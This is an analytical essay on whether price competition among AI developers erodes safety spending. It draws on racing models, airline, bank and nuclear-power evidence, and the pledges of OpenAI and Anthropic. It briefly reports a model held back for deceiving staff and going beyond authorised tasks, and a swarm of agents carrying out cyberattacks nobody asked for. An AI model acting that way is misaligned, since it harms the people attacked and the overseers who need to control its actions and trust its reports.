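*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known formal treatment of racing, models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's s is the probability that the AI works rather than causing a disaster.

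A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is what the paper calls enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 1, the least capable team can catch up with the most capable possible rival by giving up all its precautions. If µ is 4, giving them up closes only a quarter of that gap.

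Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, because s is the chance that the AI works and e is how much the team prefers the success to be its own. The gain is therefore εse/µ. Against this, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

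s = µ/(en), or s = 1 if µ is at least en.

The table gives the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas when e = 1, with two other cases in which teams know more.

| Weight of skill (µ) | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
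| 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

The risk falls as skill matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. It normally rises with the number of teams, except when each team knows only its own capability, skill matters a lot and enmity is fairly low. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. Lower enmity also greatly reduces the risk. Halving e eliminates the 50% risk in the first row.

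Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. The AI industry looks most like the last column, since developers publish test scores and customers compare new models within days. In that case the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. With e = 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.1 allows only 0.1. If something like this holds for real developers, the shrinking leads of the past two years have reduced how cautious they can be as well as the prices they can charge.

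The percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out prices and revenue. In it, safety work slows a team down but costs no money, and the race happens only once. Real developers release AI models every few weeks, earn billions of dollars even in second place, and can regain a lost lead within months. A company that expects to sell many more AI models has a reason to avoid a small accident now, and it can learn from one if it happens.

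It isn't clear how to add a price war to the model. A price war that eliminates the winner's profits would make losing less bad, which works like lower enmity, but one that bankrupts the runner-up would make losing worse.

### Airlines

In industries that record their accidents, economists have better data on whether poor finances make companies less safe. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, so that those accidents couldn't have caused the low profits. Rose also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign flights, conditions in Alaska and changes over time such as safer aircraft.

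A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is only borderline statistically significant. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which is strong evidence against the explanation that good managers simply produce both profits and safety.

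The effect seems to come mainly from smaller airlines, as Rose found no clear link between profits and accidents at the largest ones. Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that stopped short of an accident. At the smallest airlines in the sample, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reported incidents, while the largest airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that Federal Aviation Administration inspections may constrain them more tightly. The accident data show no rise in risk after the government deregulated the industry in 1978.

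Anthropic can raise money more easily than almost any company in history, so it resembles a large airline in that respect. Its adjusted margin fell by about five percentage points between the second and third quarters of 2026. Applying Rose's main estimate mechanically gives 5% more accidents for a fall of that size, and about 20% more for a fall from 19% to zero. The estimate can't be reliably extended to AI, but it suggests that thin margins can have a real but not enormous effect. Financial pressure could affect AI developers more than airlines, because a regulator sets minimum standards for every airline, however poor, and AI developers have no equivalent minimum.

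According to Brigham Young University, where the researcher Madsen worked on it, a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. Airlines were at most risk close to the target, where a small saving might determine whether they reached it. Madsen doesn't think managers consciously cut safety to meet a profit goal. The finding is a reason to worry about Anthropic's position, since it now has to report results every quarter and is hovering around break-even.

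### Banks

Banking offers the closest test of whether a company takes more risks when competition leaves it with less to lose. American deposit insurance long charged banks the same rate regardless of their risk, so a bank's owners could keep the gains from taking risks and leave the insurer with much of the losses. The system still worked well for decades before serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. Keeley (1988), in *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking*, proposed that competition had reduced the value of a bank's charter, its permission to operate, and tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986.

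Suppose a bank's charter is worth $100 million in future profits, and its owners can take a gamble with an even chance of winning $60 million or going bankrupt. On average, the gamble gains $30 million but loses $50 million in charter value, so the owners refuse it. If competition reduces the charter's value to $40 million, the average loss drops to $20 million and the gamble becomes attractive.

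In the version he published in 1990, Keeley describes how banks can increase their risk by buying riskier assets or by holding less capital to absorb losses. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, say Keeley linked falling charter values in the 1960s and 1970s to rising bank risk. In their own data from 1986 to 2003, charter value restrained risk-taking less in later years, even though charters had become more valuable. They connect this to stricter supervision and higher capital, which may have made banks' own caution matter less.

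*Banking market structure and financial stability* (Gan, 2004) explains why studies after Keeley's gave mixed results. Researchers usually estimated a bank's charter value by comparing its market value with its accounting value, but market value also includes the benefit of deposit insurance, which is greater for risky banks. Bad loans also lower market value directly, so low value and high risk can be linked even if no bank chose to take more risk.

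To get round this, Gan studied how Texas savings banks behaved when oil prices collapsed in 1986 and brought property prices down. The crash wiped out the banks' current profits for reasons outside their control, so their future business was most of what they still had to lose. Banks with good prospects tended to become more cautious, and those with poor prospects to gamble. Gan also found that banks facing less local competition had more valuable prospects to begin with.

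If AI developers behave in the same way, the greatest danger in a price war would come from a developer that had fallen behind, was running out of money and could recover only by releasing something spectacular. The price war would not make every developer slightly less careful. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't in that position, but a weaker rival could be. The comparison is imperfect because no government insures AI developers' lenders. But developers are similarly shielded, because strangers would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe.

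### Nuclear power

Nuclear power offers evidence in the opposite direction. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, price-regulated American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compares changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that weren't. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all reactors equally, such as a new national rule.

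Safety improved at the reactors under new ownership. Hausman reports fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure for workers, although the estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Other economists found that the reactors also ran more, with output rising by 10 percentage points.

Hausman's explanation is that a running reactor is extremely profitable because it costs much less to run than the fossil-fuel plants it competes with. An owner exposed to market prices loses those profits if an accident shuts the reactor down, and so has a strong reason to maintain it well. A regulated utility had less reason to do so because it could recover its costs from customers.

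*Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a later re-analysis, corrects what it describes as problems with this research's methods and data. With those corrections, the effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns is much smaller, and it is not statistically significant if 2008 and 2009 are left out. It seems safer to conclude that competition didn't measurably harm reactor safety than that competition improved it.

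Developers can also lose sales when a model goes offline, as Anthropic did when it had to switch off Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. But Hausman stresses that the mechanism depends on a strict regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and warns that an owner facing permanent closure might skip repairs. Nuclear operators also don't win customers by starting up a new kind of reactor a month before their rivals, so the study offers some evidence about whether a profitable company will look after a product it already sells, but very little about whether it will wait before releasing the next one. Hausman also couldn't measure the risk of a catastrophe, only the smaller events that presumably go with it.

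### OpenAI's 20% pledge

Among AI developers, the clearest case of failure to deliver promised safety resources is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing to its Superalignment team. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team never came close to using the 20% it had been promised.

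OpenAI refused requests for computing in the first year of its four-year pledge, which is hard to reconcile with a serious plan to supply most of the computing later. It could in theory still have done so, since the team broke up within that first year.

This is good evidence against premise 4, but weak evidence that price competition was the cause. OpenAI had little competition at the frontier for most of that period, and charged almost four times as much for GPT-4's input tokens as it now charges for its best model. But it was short of chips, and any chip the safety team used couldn't serve ChatGPT's fast-growing audience or train the next model. Enormous opportunities can give a company as much reason to limit safety research as thin margins can.

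### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's broken commitment concerned when to stop building, not how much to spend. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. According to the original text, quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more powerful than the safeguards could handle. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. Outsiders mostly remembered the promise to pause. One longtime critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the sirens.

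Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with judgements. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of safety goals that it calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular reports on risk, and outside review in some cases. It also turned some of its safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

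Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's policy adds that if one developer pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, largely accepted this reasoning. It noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place, and argued that an honest policy is better than a promise nobody expects the company to keep.

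It is reasonable to argue that a less careful rival would build the next model anyway, but a developer can make that argument at almost any level of danger. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it commits the company before the argument becomes tempting. Forecasters had already stopped expecting a pause. A prediction market's estimate of the chance that the policy would ever lead to one fell with each revision, from about a third to about 2% by June 2026.

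Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the timing of these changes with Anthropic's valuation. The commitment existed when the company was worth about $4 billion and remained until at least September 2025, when it was worth $183 billion. Anthropic dropped it in the same month as a funding round at a $380 billion valuation. The post doesn't claim that the money caused the change, and it is right not to, because Anthropic's value rose so steadily that almost any decision would have coincided with a new record.

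A shortage of money probably didn't cause the change, because Anthropic had just raised $30 billion and the steepest price cuts were still five months away. Kaplan explained the change in terms of rivals' capabilities, not their prices. It therefore supports the worry about racing for a large prize much more than the worry about thin margins.

Anthropic repeated the position after it decided to sell shares. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June the company suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided other leading developers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for its rivals, but would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. Mowshowitz also takes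 it to mean that Anthropic doesn't fully maximise profit. The company seems willing to give up some money for safety, but not its place at the frontier.

### Models that developers held back

The best counterexample is that OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the middle of the price war. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, before a planned release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shown more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

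OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra a week after Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, which a developer that always put speed first would not have done. But the delay did OpenAI fairly little commercial harm. It still had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old, and on 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable to GPT-6 Astra in use at a fraction of the price. The fault would also have worried paying customers, because a company that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want it to deceive staff or go beyond its instructions. The decision shows that OpenAI will accept a delay under competitive pressure when a safety problem is also a product problem. It would be stronger evidence for premise 4 if the fault had endangered only people who weren't OpenAI's customers.

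Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos in April 2026 is closer to that case. The company said the model could find thousands of unpatched security holes in every major operating system and browser, and offered it to only about forty companies, Tech Trenches reports. The main danger was to people whose computers criminals might attack, many of whom would never have bought anything from Anthropic. Two months later, the company released Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards, to the general public.

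Anthropic's revenue averaged about $3.9 billion a month in that quarter. If selling the model widely would have added 10% to that, waiting two months cost roughly $770 million in revenue, more than two years' pay for the 300 researchers in the earlier example. The true cost was probably lower, because Anthropic was short of computing power that spring and a large new model would have taken chips from customers already paying for other models.

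Anthropic's restriction on Mythos also worked less well than intended. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement by using a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems. Withholding a model reduces the danger only if the developer also spends enough on security to keep unauthorised users out.

Cutting off customers who break its rules is a continuing expense for Anthropic. Such customers brought in 5–7% of revenue, which at third-quarter sales would be $850 million to $1.2 billion every three months. If Anthropic gives up most of that, enforcement may cost it more than its safety researchers do. But Anthropic had already collected the money behind this figure, so the figure doesn't show that it gave up revenue in the past. Some of the enforcement also protects Anthropic from rivals that copy its models, and when chips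 are scarce it can sell the freed capacity to other customers.

These decisions show that developers sometimes give up sales under pressure, mostly for weeks or months and when they have something else to sell. The commitments they abandoned were open-ended, and a developer that honoured them could have fallen behind the frontier. None of the decisions shows whether safety budgets rose or fell.

### Whether Anthropic's governance protects safety spending

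Anthropic's share sale brought in a large group of new owners, many of whom presumably care more about profit than safety, but they have little formal power to demand cuts to safety spending. The founders can outvote them on ordinary matters with a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic also issues non-voting shares, mainly to strategic business partners, so the companies that sell it computing can't easily use their stakes to demand faster growth. An activist investor who wanted to halve the safety budget would have to persuade the founders or the trust.

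These arrangements protect Anthropic's managers from shareholders much better than they protect safety work from the managers. They set no minimum for safety spending. If the chief executive proposed a cut, the directors chosen by the trust, who have been a majority since 14 April 2026, could refuse. But if Mowshowitz is right, the founders and employees could then overrule the trust. A serious dispute would probably be about delaying an important release, and most employees own shares that would lose value if the delay went badly. The founders have promised to give away most of their wealth, which weakens their financial motive but doesn't remove their wish to beat competitors.

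The trust has gained some authority since Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Under version 3.2 of the scaling policy, it can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* objects that these powers cover models Anthropic has already built and don't let the trust decide whether to train the next one. The trust could in principle replace directors until the board did what it wanted, but that would be a slow and drastic way to stop a training run.

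Shareholders can also pressure Anthropic without voting. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* describes how, if OpenAI released a more powerful model first, analysts might decide that Anthropic was slow and too safe, even if it had been right to wait. A lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money and harder to pay staff in shares. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a PitchBook calculation that Anthropic's valuation in May made sense only if its revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030, at least four times the run rate of October 2026. A company with that target can pay for a large safety department much more easily than it can accept a long delay.

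Straight Arrow News also reports that Anthropic has been spending almost all its revenue on research and development, and that its leaders expect that share to fall to 65% in the coming years. Safety research needn't shrink. If revenue doubled while the share fell from 100% to 65%, the research budget would grow by 30%. But if a price war stopped revenue from growing, the same fall in share would cut the budget by about a third, and the founders and the board would have to decide how much of the cut fell on safety.

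## Whether commercial success changes what rivals and governments do

Even if competition cuts safety budgets, a successful developer might make AI safer by changing how others behave. This is premise 5, and it matters a lot because Anthropic builds only a few of the world's powerful models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the idea a "race to the top".

### Four kinds of influence

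*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how the race is meant to work. Rivals adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract staff, and sometimes customers, so rivals copy those practices. Published analyses of risk help the public and lawmakers oversee the industry. Amodei thinks all this works best for the leading company, but also to some extent for others.

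A company doesn't need market share or a frontier model for rivals to copy a method it publishes, since a university could have published the same method. Rivals are more cautious about adopting a practice that takes time or money, and may first want to see another company follow it and stay in business. That company has to be commercially viable, but not necessarily large.

Influence through customers depends more on market share. If thousands of companies get a detailed safety report with every Claude model, some will ask their next supplier for one too. But customers can also press developers to drop safety measures, as they did when they made Anthropic give up its data-retention rule. And they can set standards without the leading developers. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis launched an index to help buyers compare how reliably models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless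 ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) names more than twenty industry partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Cisco, but not Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A company probably needs a frontier model and high pay to influence rivals through hiring, because it competes for people who could work at any leading developer. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, but Amodei has an obvious interest in believing it and doesn't name a practice that spread this way.

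Lawmakers listen to companies that know the technology, but also to people with no product to sell. Around the start of October 2026, the UN Security Council heard from Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who runs a nonprofit laboratory. Bengio thought the three speeches were very similar.

### The spread of safety frameworks

Published safety frameworks are the best evidence for premise 5. In a framework, a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. All three call for stronger safeguards as models become more capable, as we would expect if OpenAI and Google DeepMind had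 copied Anthropic.

But governments were asking for much the same thing. In July 2023, seven companies, including these three, made voluntary promises to the White House about testing and security. The British government then asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and a week before the summit OpenAI announced that it was working on one. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before a second summit, in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to write one. Meta published its own in February 2025, a week before the deadline set in Seoul.

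The dates cluster around summits, so governments probably strongly influenced when companies published. Anthropic probably had more influence on what they wrote, because its policy was the first full example. It shares that credit with ARC Evals, a small nonprofit since renamed METR, which developed much of the thinking behind such policies and had no product. Dubach adds that the three frameworks may be similar partly because large laboratories under the same regulatory pressure reached similar answers.

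Anthropic's clearest success in influencing rivals therefore began in 2023, when it had a good model and a respected staff but hardly any sales. This counts against the argument that influence requires commercial success, although rivals would have had less reason to follow Anthropic's policy if the company had gone bankrupt in 2024.

Looser rules can spread in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The following February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode also criticises Anthropic for being the first to add a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on models used only inside the company. Amodei defends both of Anthropic's changes as necessary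 for flexibility.

### Whether rivals have caught up

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, publishes grades from an independent panel of experts on developers' safety practices twice a year. The table shows the overall scores of the top three developers on a scale where 4 is an A and 2 is a C. The latest scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

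| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2.64 | 2.10 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind closed about a third of the gap between their scores and Anthropic's in the second half of 2025, but the gap has not narrowed since. Anthropic's score hardly changed, so at best the company has been raising its rivals' scores towards a C+.

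The rest of the industry is much further behind. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) described a growing divide between the top three and developers such as xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, including in their safety frameworks. Meta has since risen from sixth to fourth, but xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all got failing grades in July, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). So good practice seems to have spread mostly among companies that compete for the same researchers and corporate customers.

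The grades depend partly on what companies disclose, so a secretive developer could be safer than its grade suggests. The index itself is another possible cause of any improvement, since the Future of Life Institute (2026) publishes it to put reputational pressure on developers. The institute does this because competition may reward profits over safety.

### Influence on the law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not, and had asked Newsom to count developers as compliant if they met federal or European standards instead. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in the law at a politically dangerous time and argued for a stronger version than the one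 that passed.

Anthropic took a political risk that OpenAI avoided, but it's hard to tell how much difference this made. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill, even though Anthropic had told him that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. SB 53 may have passed mainly because it required less. The leading developers were already voluntarily doing much of what it requires. The law is still useful because a company can no longer quietly withdraw its framework. The earlier voluntary frameworks probably also helped lawmakers argue that the rules were practical.

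Anthropic was less clearly ahead of OpenAI in supporting New York's RAISE Act. After the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI then expressed support. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund a political group that opposed the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

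In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

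Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would owe no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model, but the draft doesn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, but considers the draft's provisions on company security and automated AI research better.

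The draft wouldn't require auditors to meet any standard, and developers could choose and pay them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. That competition could weaken safety checks even if developers' profit margins recovered.

Anthropic called the proposals sensible, but after safety advocates responded angrily, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. The episode supports half of the theory about lawmakers, in that Anthropic's position got its ideas in front of Congress. But Anthropic used that access to suggest a bill that many of its natural allies thought was worse than an existing one. The government's export controls on Fable may explain why Anthropic wanted courts to restrain officials, but a small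 nonprofit would not have had that conflict of interest.

### The calls to slow down

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. It gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

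Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs xAI's parent company SpaceX, all responded favourably. The Business Index's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google Just Signalled Who Really Sets AI's Rules* (2026) reports that the three leading developers had already been discussing safety rules for weeks. By November, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

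This is the strongest evidence that a leading company can move others, but here too the companies were reacting to the same events. OpenAI's incident had alarmed the whole industry, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for help in pacing development in a July open letter. Rivals have also given up little so far by offering their support. A promise to slow down if everyone else does is easy to make, and Amodei acknowledges that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination. Competition law, for example, limits what rivals may agree among themselves.

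In November, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. Karpf (2026) makes a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but from a position much friendlier to regulation. Karpf agrees that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when it asked everyone to slow down.

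Whether a speed limit would help Anthropic depends on which companies it covers. In the earlier example, the leader starts 20 points ahead, which is worth $12 million a month, and its rival catches up by three points a month. If both have to stop improving for three months, the leader keeps its whole premium, a total of $36 million. If only the leader has to stop, its lead shrinks to 11 points or less. A rule that covered every company near the frontier could therefore protect the leaders from price competition, while one that left out cheaper rivals would make that competition worse. Sacks's charge is reasonable in the first case. But the same rule could also make the public safer, so Anthropic's gain alone doesn't show that it is a bad rule.

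### The case that success makes the race worse

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it warns could escape human control, while using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

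The center made three charges against Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. It said that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that the company dropped its commitment to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The first charge is a serious problem for premise 5. If a reputation for safety attracts money and talented staff, and the company uses both to build stronger models sooner, that reputation speeds up the race it was supposed to make safer.

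*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than a thousand people had signed within a week. They include Nobel laureates, AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can't all object for the same reason. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who lead the Future of Life Institute, also signed. Their institute had ranked Anthropic first of nine developers in July, but with a grade of C+, which is compatible with being unsafe.

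In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), published in October, Bengio addresses those companies' employees. Bengio accepts that they have real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public doesn't have, but thinks that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's aim of shipping its next model. Each American company believes that it must win the race because only it will behave morally, and all of them say they must beat China. Bengio rejects these arguments because no company or country is prepared to safely build the AI they are racing to develop.

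Bengio's alternative is LawZero, the nonprofit laboratory he founded in Montreal. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to it in October. At the earlier estimate of $1 million per researcher, that would employ 200 people for a year if none of it went to computing. That makes leaving a realistic choice for some researchers, but it is nowhere near enough to replace the safety teams at all the frontier developers. The companies could also become less careful if their most cautious employees leave.

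Amodei concedes part of the critics' case, writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but "also accelerates the field". In an early example, reported by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel in *The Atlantic* in 2023, OpenAI's leaders decided to release ChatGPT after hearing rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Anthropic was holding Claude back at the time, but it still sped up OpenAI because OpenAI had to guess Anthropic's plans.

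### What would have happened without Anthropic

Anthropic usually replies that if it did not build frontier models, less careful companies would lead the field. This argument is strongest if those companies would have advanced just as fast without Anthropic.

Suppose the first company to build extremely powerful AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. These percentages are invented. If only careless companies compete, the risk is 20%. If a careful company joins and has a one-in-four chance of coming first, the risk falls to 17.5%, provided its rivals don't change. If its presence makes the rivals hurry and raises their risk to 24%, the overall risk is 20.5%, and the careful company should have stayed out. If the rivals instead copy its practices and their risk falls to 16%, the overall risk is 14.5%. Under these assumptions, a careful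 company's effect on its rivals can easily matter more than its own chance of winning.

Much of Anthropic's technical talent would probably have worked on frontier models anyway. Roughly fourteen researchers left OpenAI with Anthropic's founders. If they had all stayed, OpenAI would have had their skills, but also more senior people arguing for caution. Dubach describes another possible path. In November 2023, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the job of running OpenAI, or a merger of the two companies. A merger would have removed one competitor, but it might have failed within days, since OpenAI's staff were demanding Altman's return.

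Anthropic's earliest funding probably would not have gone to rivals otherwise, because donors like Jaan Tallinn backed the company largely because of safety and could have funded research elsewhere. Later investors were looking for returns. Microsoft and Nvidia both promised Anthropic billions in November 2025 while also backing OpenAI, so they presumably would have kept investing in AI without Anthropic, though not necessarily as much.

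Chips are a better test, because a chip that one developer rents isn't available to another. Anthropic paid high prices for computing at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, and much of that capacity would probably have gone to someone else otherwise. This supports Anthropic's reply in the short run. Over several years, however, its commitments to buy computing give suppliers a reason to build data centres and chips they might not otherwise build. Anthropic probably took a lot of its early talent from rivals, but its later success has probably made the whole race bigger.

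### What a price war does to influence

Price competition makes costly safety practices harder to spread. Suppose serving a million tokens costs a rival $3, and copying Anthropic's filters would add 15 cents. The filters would use up about 2% of the rival's $7 margin at a price of $10, but half of its 30-cent margin at a price of $3.30. Rivals can still copy cheap methods, such as a better way of training a model to refuse harmful requests, and may do so quickly if the method also improves the product.

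Dubach suggests comparing how fast safety practices spread with how fast capabilities do. After Anthropic published its safety framework, OpenAI took three months to publish one, Google DeepMind eight and Meta more than sixteen. In 2026, cheaper models came close to Anthropic's best within weeks. Capability seems to be spreading faster, although writing a policy and matching a model are very different tasks.

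Cheap rivals can ignore a leader's norms if their customers don't care about those norms. Open-weight models already handled more than half of the tokens that went through Vercel in August, and DeepSeek's failing grade evidently didn't prevent this. Some norms don't make sense for an open-weight model, because a developer can filter its own service and monitor it for misuse, but anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filter or the monitoring. For this reason, Artificial Analysis tests open-weight models without filters.

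Recruitment also puts little pressure on rivals such as DeepSeek to change. Losing a researcher to Anthropic might persuade OpenAI to change, but DeepSeek recruits mainly in China and may never have competed for that person. A price war could also reduce the value of the shares Anthropic offers its staff, and it would then depend more on their belief in its mission when competing with other American developers for them.

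Legislation can reach companies that don't voluntarily follow a good example, if lawmakers write it broadly enough. Anthropic's draft federal bill includes a training threshold of 10²⁵ calculations and a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). The training threshold in SB 53 is ten times higher. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of about six calculations per active parameter per token, training it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the draft bill's threshold. Newer Chinese models may well exceed that threshold, but many of their developers could still have too little revenue for the bill to cover them.

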